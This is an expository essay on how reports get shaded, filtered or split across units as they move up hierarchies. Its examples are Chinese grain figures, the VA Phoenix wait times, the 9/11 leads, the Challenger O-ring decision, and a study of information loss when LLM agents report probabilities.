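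James Detert and Ethan Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers of a restaurant chain. Employees who saw their manager as open to suggestions spoke up more, apparently because they felt safer, and this link was strongest among the best performers. The causation could partly run the other way, since employees who speak up and get a civil answer will come to see their manager as open. Burris (2012) later found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, so the fear that Milliken and her colleagues heard about has some basis.

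Some employees stay silent because they expect nothing to change, not because they are afraid. A promise not to punish anyone may reassure the frightened, but those who think speaking up is pointless will want to see a manager act on something an employee has raised. Elad Sherf and colleagues found support for this in 2021, reporting that silence was more closely related to how safe employees felt, and speaking up to how much effect they thought they had.

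### Complaints about Chinese officials

Most of these studies had to rely on what people said about their own reporting. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen's *Concealing Corruption* (2018) instead compares Chinese citizens' online complaints with the reports that an agency monitoring those complaints sent to higher officials. Pan and Chen obtained internal communications between the agency and those officials. The complaints were public, so they also knew what the agency could have passed on.

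The agency systematically kept complaints of corruption from higher officials when the complaints implicated lower-level officials or people tied to them by patronage. It did so mostly by leaving the wrongdoing out of its summaries. It seldom falsified anything and did not rely on deleting complaints. Omission carried little risk because the agency had to summarize anyway, so a superior who discovered that something was missing couldn't easily prove that it was deliberate.

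Whether the agency omitted an accusation depended on the accused person's connections, which is difficult to explain unless someone was protecting him. A careful office might leave out accusations it can't confirm, since accusations of corruption may often be false, but it should do so whoever the accused knows. The study doesn't establish whether the higher officials learned of the same cases in other ways. In principle, they could have read the complaints online themselves, though the agency existed to spare them that work.

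### Grain reports in the Great Famine

Perhaps the most destructive case of shaded reporting preceded China's famine of 1959 to 1961. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid growth, local officials competed to announce record harvests. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, but later official statistics put it at 200 million. The state took its share of grain assuming the countryside had plenty. Estimates of the deaths that followed range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

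Ziying Fan, Wei Xiong and Li-An Zhou, in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016), attribute the inflated harvest figures to incentives within the government hierarchy. Local officials knew roughly how much had been harvested, while the superiors who judged them had little to go on besides their reports. Once some officials had exaggerated, an honest one looked like a failure next to his neighbors. Each level also added up already inflated figures from below, so even an honest official higher up would have passed on a false total.

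James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011) tested whether career incentives mattered by comparing provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had no vote. Promotion to full membership brought much greater status and privileges, so alternates had more to gain from impressing Beijing. In the alternates' provinces, the measure of excessive grain procurement was about 3 percent higher, which corresponded to about 1.1 additional deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen estimate that rank alone explains about 17 percent of the excess death rate.

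The comparison is based on the grain that officials took, not the harvests they reported. An ambitious leader might have collected too much out of zeal, without exaggerating any harvest. The comparison is therefore good evidence that careers influenced officials' behavior, but only indirect evidence that careers influenced their reports.

Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to lie. In the famine years, death rates were higher in rural areas that produced more food per person, contrary to what one would expect. They attribute this to a procurement system that set quotas from expected production, took a larger share from productive regions, and could not adjust when the actual harvest fell short. When a normally productive region had a bad harvest, the state took grain its people needed to live, even if every local report was accurate.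 The two explanations overlap, since a government that can't trust this year's reports has a reason to base quotas on older figures.

Some accurate information also reached the top. In the summer of 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the exaggerated figures and the campaign's other failures. Mao dismissed him, and the party began a new campaign against "rightists". Officials who might have corrected their figures now had a strong reason not to. This is close to Betts's view that leaders often hear correct reports and reject them, but it also shows that rejecting one report can discourage accurate reports later.

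### Outside authoritarian states

The Chinese evidence may not apply well to a company or a democratic government. A plant manager who reports a bad year may lose his bonus, but a Chinese official in 1959 could lose his position and his freedom, and he had no other employer to turn to. No opposition party or independent newspaper would have challenged his figures. In a company, customers leave, auditors visit and bills come due, which limits how long a false report can last. Governments can create similar checks, such as pollution monitors that send readings automatically.

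But ordinary rewards can be enough to make subordinates shade a report that is hard to check. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined how long patients in Phoenix, Arizona, had waited for a first primary care appointment. For a sample of 226 veterans, the Phoenix hospital system's reported figures gave an average wait of 24 days, but the inspector general's staff checked the records and found an average of 115. At least 1,700 other veterans were waiting for appointments but were not on the official waiting list. Local managers' awards and raises depended partly on reported waiting times.

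## Evidence divided among units that report separately

The Veterans Affairs managers reported false figures, but leaders can also miss something important when everything they hear is true. This happens because a fact may mean little to the office that holds it until someone combines it with a fact from another office. This was part of Wilensky's complaint about specialization. One of the best-documented examples is the American government's handling of leads before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

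### Leads before the September attacks

The 9/11 Commission traced these leads through the agencies' files and described most of them in *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of its 2004 report. Some of the leads never reached the people who could have used them.

In January 2000, the CIA watched a meeting in Kuala Lumpur attended by Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who later took part in the 11 September hijackings. The CIA learned that Mihdhar had an American visa and, in March, that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI. A year later, an informant who worked with both agencies said he was 90 percent certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, an al Qaeda official. Khallad had helped direct the bombing of the USS Cole, a Navy destroyer. His apparent presence in Kuala Lumpur made Mihdhar look more dangerous, but the FBI's main Cole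 investigators did not hear of the identification until after 11 September.

Nobody seems to have hidden the identification from the FBI. The informant spoke almost no English, meetings with him had to be short, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate for his FBI colleague. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI agent could not see, and the CIA officer may not have realized that it mattered.

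On 11 June 2001, analysts from both agencies showed some of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to Cole investigators in New York. The investigators asked why anyone had been following the people in them. An FBI analyst, whom the commission calls "Jane", had intelligence reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the investigators would have recognized from an earlier case. She concluded that restrictions on the reports barred her from sharing them. A CIA analyst, "Dave", knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not think he was authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he had answers. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

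A month after the meeting, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. He addressed it to managers at headquarters, among others, but the managers did not see it until after the attacks.

Other leads did reach senior people or the right office, but nobody there connected them. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had spent the summer warning that al Qaeda was planning something big. On 23 August he received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" about Zacarias Moussaoui, whom immigration officers had arrested in Minnesota. Moussaoui knew little about flying but had paid cash for training on a Boeing 747 simulator. Tenet saw no link to al Qaeda, considered the matter an FBI case, and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director first heard of the arrest on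 11 September.

The CIA also had three pieces of information about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the planner of the attacks. In April its analysts began studying a man known only as "Mukhtar", who seemed to be planning terrorist acts with an al Qaeda lieutenant. In June a source described Mohammed as recruiting people to go to the United States and carry out attacks for bin Laden. On 28 August the CIA received a cable giving Mohammed's nickname as Mukhtar. Because Mohammed was already under indictment, the CIA had assigned him to a branch that tracked fugitives, and no unit had the job of working out what new information about him meant.

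The 9/11 Commission lists ten missed opportunities. The first six are mostly cases in which an agency did not pass information on. In the other four, people had the information but did not recognize its significance or connect it with anything else. More sharing would have helped in the first six cases, but it could have made those connections even harder to see in the other four by giving the same readers more to compare. After the attacks, officials began circulating nearly every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president.

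### Hindsight

The commission chose these leads knowing what they led to, and it repeats Wohlstetter's warning about hindsight. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings or more. Comparing every report with every other isn't practical, because a thousand reports make 499,500 possible pairs, and the Mukhtar case required combining three reports.

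The commission also did not claim that connecting the leads would have stopped the attacks. It thought that investigators who started looking for Mihdhar and Hazmi on 23 August would have needed luck as well as skill to find them in time. The agent who wrote the Phoenix memo was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. The commission did not believe that acting on his memo would have uncovered the plot, though it thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

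Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researchers decide in advance which answer is right. In a "hidden profile" experiment, a group chooses between options. Everyone knows some of the facts, but each of the others is known to only one member, and the best option is apparent only when the group combines them all. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups talked substantially more about the facts everyone knew than about those only one member knew, and that they found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information. The members could talk to one another freely, which offices that only send reports upward cannot do.

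### Two honest reports that settle nothing

Chu and Shen (2026) give a very small example of the problem in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* One agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the delivery is independent of the order. A superior asks each agent how likely it is that the connectors match. Each agent's honest answer is 50 percent, whichever type it has seen. The superior learns nothing from the two reports, but would have known whether the connectors matched if each agent had named the type it saw.

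Neither agent left out information about the match, because neither had any on its own. We find no loss when we apply the data processing inequality to each report separately, and see the loss only when we consider the two reports together.

Chu and Shen call this the reporting loss. Let Y be the outcome (here, whether the connectors match), S any information that everyone shares, U all the agents' private evidence, and P* the probabilities they would report if they made no mistakes. Then

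```
reporting loss = I(Y; U | S, P*) = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)
```

The middle expression, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the evidence would still reduce uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already had the reports. H is the uncertainty that remains. In the connector example, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the two types leave none, so the loss is one bit, the entire initial uncertainty about the outcome. (Chu and Shen use nats, which are based on natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.693 nats.) Since P* is already free of mistakes, better forecasters could not reduce the loss. To reduce it, the agents would have to report something other than their probability of a match.

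### When probabilities are enough

The reporting loss is zero if the agents' evidence is conditionally independent. This means that once we know the outcome and the shared information, one agent's evidence gives no further clue to another's. Sensors on a machine meet this condition if their errors are unrelated. The superior can then recover the right answer from the probabilities alone, provided he combines them properly. For n agents the formula is

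```
joint odds = (odds from agent 1 × ... × odds from agent n) / (shared odds)^(n−1)
```

The shared odds are those implied by the shared information alone. The division is necessary because every agent has already counted that information once.

In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, a machine has a fault half the time. Three agents each have a sensor that is right 70 percent of the time, and all three see the result of the same inspection. Suppose the inspection is right 75 percent of the time and indicates a fault, while all three sensors indicate that the machine is fine. Each agent weighs the inspection against its own sensor and honestly reports a 56 percent chance of a fault. A superior who averaged the reports would also get 56 percent. But the inspection should count only once against the three sensors, and the formula then gives 19 percent.

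Chu and Shen tested language models on synthetic tasks like these, for which they could calculate the exact answer. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, all fairly small models that anyone can download. In the machine task, the formula recovered the exact answer from both Qwen models' reports for all 32 combinations of readings and inspection reliability.

Combining the agents' probabilities worked much less well on a harder version of the connector task, in which orders and products also differ in capacity and operating temperature. With all three models, it gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves to a model, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so the errors with those models came from what they had been asked to report. If a higher rating always satisfies a lower requirement,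 46 of the 64 possible combinations are mismatches, so always answering "no match" would do about as well as combining the probabilities.

Chu and Shen also varied the reporting loss across nine settings of another task. For the larger Qwen model, the loss predicted to within 0.020 nats how much worse the combined probabilities would do than the full facts. The smaller model's results deviated more from the prediction because the model itself made mistakes in estimating probabilities and in reading complete evidence.

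Forwarding facts helps only if the right ones are sent. When the Qwen models took turns choosing which specifications to send, within a tight length limit, they got only 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. The instructions advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, but three mattered, and the temperature requirement was usually missing. When given all the facts, the same models answered every missed case correctly.

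The connector example is extreme because the types are equally common. Suppose instead that 60 percent of orders and 60 percent of deliveries are type A. An agent that sees an A reports a 60 percent chance of a match, and an agent that sees a B reports 40 percent. A superior who knows these percentages can work out both types from the reports. Two reports of 40 percent would mean two type Bs, and therefore a certain match. But if he averaged them, he would think a match unlikely, and if the agents rounded their answers to "about even", he would learn nothing from the reports, as in the original example.

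Repeated exchanges can also combine evidence that a single round of reports would leave separate. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study two agents who take turns stating how likely an action is to be right. In one case that follows from their model, Alice has the first and third clues and Bob has the second. Alice reports 70 percent, Bob adds his clue and reports 55, and Alice then adds her other clue and reports 45, which is the correct probability given all three. If they exchange only recommendations, both keep recommending the action. With clues of these strengths, choices based on recommendations alone differ from those based on all three clues a quarter of the time.

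This works only if the probabilities are accurate. When Shi and colleagues had language models exchange probabilities while solving a maze, the models often did no better than with plain recommendations until the researchers corrected the probabilities for bias. And in the original connector example, neither agent would learn anything, however often they repeated "50 percent".

### Asking before the report is written

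In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a manual that lists which error codes require a repair, and another agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual has to report without knowing the code, it must send enough information to cover every code, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of codes. With 1,024 codes, the other agent could instead send its code in ten bits and get the answer back in one.

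When manuals had 16 or 64 codes and messages were limited to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a sender that didn't know the code could fit seven entries in its message. These included the needed entry in 29 of 100 cases, and the reader had to guess in the rest. The two Qwen models each got 74 of the 100 cases right. When the agent with the code spoke first, each got all 100 right.

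Asking first did not help Gemma, which got 35 of 50 cases right with asking and 37 without. In 32 of the 50 exchanges the question never arrived, usually because the agent that knew the code sent an empty message. Gemma's answer was right whenever both the code and the entry arrived. Asking also took three model calls instead of one, and it lost its advantage when the sender could compress the whole manual into the space available, which a compact encoding made possible for these two sizes.

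A reader can still make mistakes after receiving all the information, as happened with the largest manual. Its 1,024 entries fit into a 256-token message in compressed form, so the larger Qwen model had everything it needed, but it answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When Chu and Shen gave it the same messages and eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right. Three errors are few, and a stronger model might have avoided them, but it could not recover what the 50 percent reports leave out. Tenet was in a somewhat similar position to the Qwen model in August 2001, except that nobody had told him which question to answer.

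Chu and Shen leave open how far their results apply to less artificial problems, such as the 65 hidden-profile tasks that *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses to test groups of language models. According to Chu and Shen, the groups in that paper solved 30.1 percent of the tasks, and a single model with all the facts solved 80.7 percent. The senders in Chu and Shen's own study also had an advantage over most people who write reports, because software copied the facts they chose, so they could not garble them.

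### Who knows what will matter

An organization therefore has to ask who knows which details will matter in combination, and it has to ask this before anyone writes a report. This is easy with the connectors, because a manager who knows that orders and deliveries have to match can tell both offices to report the connector type without knowing which types they have.

After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence analysts learned to imagine how a surprise attack might happen, list the signs that would precede it, and collect information on them. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not done this for attacks using aircraft. Such a list could have included a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets. The FBI offices in Phoenix and Minneapolis could then each have seen that their own lead mattered without knowing about the other's.

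But whoever writes the list (or splits a question into subquestions) first has to think of the danger and take it seriously. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration included a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

If the reporter can't know what matters, the receiver may be able to ask. In late 1999 the National Security Agency intercepted communications that mentioned a man called Nawaf. A search of its own database would have suggested his full name, Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the State Department would then have found that he had a visa. The agency saw its job as answering requests, and it received none. The New York investigators asked questions, but the people at the meeting who had the answers thought they were not allowed to give them.

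The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* criticizes the rule that officials may see only what they "need to know" for assuming that someone can tell in advance who will need the information. The commission proposed first writing each report without its secret sources, so that as many people as possible could read it, and letting any reader ask for more. It recognized that people will ask only if they can easily find the clue that prompts the question.

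The 9/11 Commission Report compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests without an attending physician to coordinate them. It recommended a national center to pool intelligence on terrorism and plan joint operations. This would give someone the job of comparing leads, but the center's staff can't read everything closely, so they have to decide which reports deserve attention before they know which ones belong together.

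## The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, had argued for a delay because of the cold. The two senior officials responsible for the launch said afterward that they had known nothing about the engineers' objections. Investigators later reconstructed who told whom what, almost hour by hour, so we can see where the warning changed as it moved up the hierarchy.

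### The joint and the reviews

Each booster was made of steel segments that crews joined in Florida. At these field joints, the rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the next, and two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the burning gas. At ignition, the pressure made the case bulge and bent the joint slightly open, so the primary ring had to fill the widening gap within a fraction of a second. If it failed, the secondary ring had to seal the gap before it grew too wide. Cold rubber is harder and reacts more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

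NASA managed the shuttle program at four levels, with Level I at the top. Contractors such as Thiokol made up Level IV. At Level III, Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters for the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and reported to Stanley Reinartz, who managed all of Marshall's shuttle projects. Arnold Aldrich ran the whole program at Level II from the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Jesse Moore, an associate administrator of NASA, was Level I. Marshall's director, William Lucas, was Mulloy and Reinartz's superior at the center but had no formal role in the chain of launch decisions.

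Before every flight, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Each level then held a flight readiness review and reported to the next, ending with Level I about two weeks before launch. *The Challenger Accident* (Dunar and Waring, 1999), a chapter in Marshall's official history, describes presentations that were most detailed at the bottom and became more general on the way up, because more projects had to share the time. For Challenger, the reviews produced several inches of paper. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), none of it mentioned the O-ring problems.

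### How damage became routine

Two Marshall engineers, John Miller and Leon Ray, asked for a redesign of the joint in 1978, three years before the shuttle first flew. They warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". Their managers sided with Thiokol, whose test firings had shown no leaks.

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a scorched primary ring. Further tests convinced Marshall that Miller and Ray were right that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint bent open. In early 1983 NASA therefore reclassified the joint from "criticality 1R" (with a backup) to "criticality 1" (without one). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives the opposite order, but the documents that Dunar and Waring cite put 1R first. Levels I and II both approved the change. Most engineers still believed that the secondary ring would nearly always work, and some paperwork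 kept the old label until after the accident.

The design had originally allowed no erosion of the rings. After a flight in February 1984 burned away 0.05 inches of one ring, Marshall's review board calculated that a ring on the next flight could lose at most 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so the board accepted the risk. NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, agreed but also asked for a formal review of the joints. He left the agency soon afterward, and Marshall and Thiokol did not present their answer until August 1985.

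The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall that cold might have contributed. Dunar and Waring trace that suggestion through the reviews for the next flight.

| Review in February 1985 | What it heard about the cold and the damage |
|---|---|
| Booster project, 8 February | A detailed account of how cold hardens the rings and could make erosion more likely |
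| Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, 12 February | Barely a mention of temperature; booster problems listed as closed |
| Marshall's director, 14 February | One sentence on the damaged joints |
| Level I, 21 February | Nothing on temperature; damage an "acceptable risk", partly because of redundancy |

The temperature evidence was dropped from the reports within 13 days, but the conclusion that the joint was safe to fly reached Level I, the top level. Thiokol had judged the joint acceptable and Mulloy doubted that temperature mattered, so neither had much reason to push for the evidence to be included. But Level I also heard that redundancy made the risk acceptable, although NASA had officially decided two years earlier that the joint had no reliable redundancy.

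In April 1985 the primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal, and gas eroded the secondary ring. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown it to be safe. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The constraint did not cover the field joints, one of which later destroyed Challenger, but anyone who had to approve six waivers would have asked about the seals.

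On 19 August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol finally briefed NASA Headquarters. They reported that 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints had eroded, called the field joint their "highest concern" and proposed a redesign, but recommended flying in the meantime. Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete from the conclusions a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Without the temperatures, the figure of 5 in 111 was like the factory's count of failed parts discussed earlier, which was correct but gave nobody a reason to look at Thursday afternoon.

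Thiokol's engineers used stronger language inside the company. In a July memo, Boisjoly warned his managers of a "catastrophe of the highest order", and in October Robert Ebeling, who led the O-ring task force, began a memo with "HELP!" Marshall's managers said they never saw these memos. On 23 January 1986 Marshall's problem-tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, because Thiokol had filed a plan to fix it.

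### The night of 27 January

On Monday 27 January, high winds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch by a day, and forecasters expected a hard frost overnight. After a Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol had any concerns about the cold, Ebeling called Boisjoly and other engineers together in Utah. They agreed that the rings would be far colder than on any previous flight. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, who asked for the engineers' recommendation and arranged a conference call with Marshall.

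Reinartz and his deputy, Judson Lovingood, both heard the discussion directly on the first call, at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, but they understood it differently. Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and he advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol had raised some questions, and he decided not to take them to Level II. At about 7:00, Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas, in his motel room, that some people at Thiokol were concerned about the seals.

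The main call began at 8:45, with 34 participants in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly described the soot from the cold launch of January 1985 as black as coal. Someone pointed out that a launch at 75°F had left soot too. Boisjoly answered that there had been less of it and it was lighter in color, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F; the forecast for launch time was about 29°F.

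Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who headed Thiokol's booster program, whether to launch, and Kilminster said he could not recommend it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

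Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson made their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president in Utah, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice president then agreed to recommend launching. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching.

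At about 11:00 Kilminster read out the new recommendation, which he then faxed. He conceded that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seal, and that more gas might get past them. He presented this, along with the reasons for expecting the joint to hold anyway, as the "engineering assessment", without mentioning that his engineers disagreed. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line had a different view, and nobody spoke. In Alabama, a Marshall engineer named Ben Powers had told his boss, John McCarty, that it was too cold to launch. Hardy had asked his advisers not to let him "make a dumb mistake", but McCarty did not tell him what Powers had said.

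In Florida, McDonald kept urging Mulloy and Reinartz to delay the launch. According to the Rogers Commission's chronology, they told him that the decision was not his concern but that they would pass on his comments. Around 11:30 they phoned Aldrich and discussed ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, but not the O-rings.

| Who | What he had heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| Mulloy and Reinartz (Level III) | The engineers' case, Thiokol's reversal and McDonald's continued objections |
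| Lucas (Marshall's director) | That some people at Thiokol had first wanted a 53°F minimum, and that everyone now agreed to launch |
| Aldrich (Level II) | Nothing about the call or the engineers' concern |
| Moore (Level I) | Nothing about the call or the engineers' concern |

Mulloy testified that he didn't know what had happened during the half hour Thiokol was off the line. When Marshall heard from the company again, it received a corporate recommendation with one signature in place of the engineers' views.

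### Would the top have stopped the launch?

The Rogers Commission blamed "incomplete and sometimes misleading information" and a management structure that let safety problems bypass key managers. The commission thought the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. The table supports the claim that information was missing, but the claim about what they would have done is harder to test because it rests largely on what officials said after the shuttle exploded.

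Aldrich's handling of a different warning that morning is better evidence. Ice had built up on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that falling pieces might damage its heat tiles. Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, was in California and told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. At the 9:00 meeting, Robert Glaysher told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich remembered him as declining to give an unqualified "go" because of a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. Aldrich reported Rockwell's reservations to Moore and recommended launching.

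The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous but also criticized NASA's response. The ice didn't cause the accident, but Aldrich went ahead despite Rockwell's doubts about conditions that no shuttle had ever flown in. His reasons were that engineers at two NASA centers had calculated that the ice would miss the orbiter, and that Rockwell's representatives would not make a recommendation when he pressed them for one.

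If Reinartz had told Aldrich only what Lucas heard, Aldrich would have learned that the experts had already settled a concern and that there was a signed recommendation to launch. Lucas did not object when he heard this, but he later testified that he would have if he had known that nearly all the engineers opposed the flight. Aldrich (2008), in *Challenger*, wrote that a full management meeting that morning would probably have brought out the previous night's discussion, and that he felt certain someone would then have called off the launch. Reinartz doubted that telling Level II would have made a difference. A call to Aldrich from McDonald might well have stopped the launch, but one from Mulloy probably would not have.

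### Danger redefined in the open

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to a schedule, but concluded that they had followed the rules. She called what went wrong the normalization of deviance. When engineers found damage that the design did not allow, they analyzed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The next time, they treated the same damage as expected and had to stretch the limit only slightly to accept slightly worse damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' "experience base" to an elastic waistband because it expanded to include larger deviations from the design.

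She also described "structural secrecy", in which an organization's divisions, ranks and reporting rules keep people from knowing things even when nobody hides them. Aldrich gave the commission an example. NASA required projects to log every flight anomaly and report it to Level II, but Marshall had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer appeared in the log. When Aldrich searched the old reviews, he found measurements of the erosion in one from 1984, a reference to that review in early 1985, and after that only remarks that the erosion had happened again and was of no concern. On 15 January 1986 Mulloy told Level I that there had been no anomalies on the previous flight, although it had come back with eroded rings.

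Mulloy had room to mention the erosion but no longer regarded it as news. Downs's calculation of how much information is lost through condensation doesn't cover this kind of loss, because his officials leave things out when they have too much to pass on. Level II had itself loosened the reporting rules in 1983, a change Aldrich says he knew nothing about.

Vaughan's account explains less well why the process she calls "open" never brought the launch constraint to Level II, and why the sentence about temperature was deleted in August 1985. It also needs an extra step to explain the decision on the night before the launch. If managers accepted damage because it was within their experience, they should have rejected a launch 24 degrees colder than any before. But Marshall's managers saw no link between temperature and damage, so they did not think the cold put the flight outside their experience.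 The reviewers expected measurements and gave little weight to Boisjoly's statement that the cold was "away from goodness."

### Marshall's defense

Dunar and Waring reject what they call the "bad communication" thesis. They argue that Marshall's managers had studied the joint, honestly concluded that it was not hazardous, and told their superiors so. Because the managers believed this, they "did not predict the accident and could not have prevented it". Ray, whose warnings Marshall had turned down, supported part of this defense, telling investigators that communication at Marshall was very good and that he felt free to phone anybody.

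The House Committee on Science and Technology had reached a similar view in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). It agreed that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns about temperature, but it considered the underlying problem to be years of poor technical decisions, since all levels of shuttle management had received information on the joint's flaws. Even the Rogers Commission thought the August 1985 briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight.

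That briefing is the best evidence in Marshall's defense, but according to Aldrich, it was meant for Moore, who did not attend, and nobody invited Level II. Those who attended heard about the erosion and the missing backup, and NASA kept flying. More complete reports might not have changed this, because the people at Marshall and Thiokol, who had the most complete information, had also judged it acceptable to keep flying.

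The history also contains much of the case against Marshall. Dunar and Waring write that officials "sometimes failed to communicate contradictory information" because their overall view of the joint was positive, and attribute this to confidence, not a cover-up. This failure is close to what March and Simon meant by uncertainty absorption. Even if the managers' confidence was sincere, they may have been able to prevent the accident. They had Thiokol's recommendation against launching, and Hardy had said he would respect it.

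NASA's managers could not practically send every detail upward. In the Los Angeles Times' *Warning Signals Were Lost* (1986), the former astronaut Deke Slayton said that if they did, NASA would launch once every ten years. The House Committee on Science and Technology complained that NASA's communication system already distributed too much information, with little indication of what was important.

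### Engineers' odds and managers' odds

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, a rate of about 1 in 68.

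In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three engineers and their manager, Lovingood, to write down the chance that one of the shuttle's main engines would fail. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. Lovingood, after some pressing, said 1 in 100,000. Yet he had urged Reinartz to alert Aldrich, so a manager can evidently have great confidence in the shuttle and still want to pass on a warning.

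These estimates show that managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of several hundred or more, but they don't show why. The engineers' doubts may have been left out as reports moved up the hierarchy, or managers may have heard them and thought them excessive. Feynman also likened flying with damaged seals to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person playing Russian roulette knows he may die, while NASA's managers, judging one launch at a time, didn't think they were taking that kind of risk.

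### Could better charts have made the case?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had the right conclusion but the wrong charts. None of the charts they faxed plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Dunar and Waring give the figures in a simple form. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had damage in the field joints. All four flights below 63°F did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

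```
7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003
```

or about 1 in 300. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, because we chose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the results.) The undamaged flights are essential here. Someone who looked only at the seven damaged ones would see four cool launches and three warm ones, and might well conclude, as Mulloy did, that damage happened at any temperature. On the call, the argument came down to just two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75.

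In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did a full analysis of the data from before the accident. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is much less certain than the finding that damage was more common at low temperatures, because it required extrapolating to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

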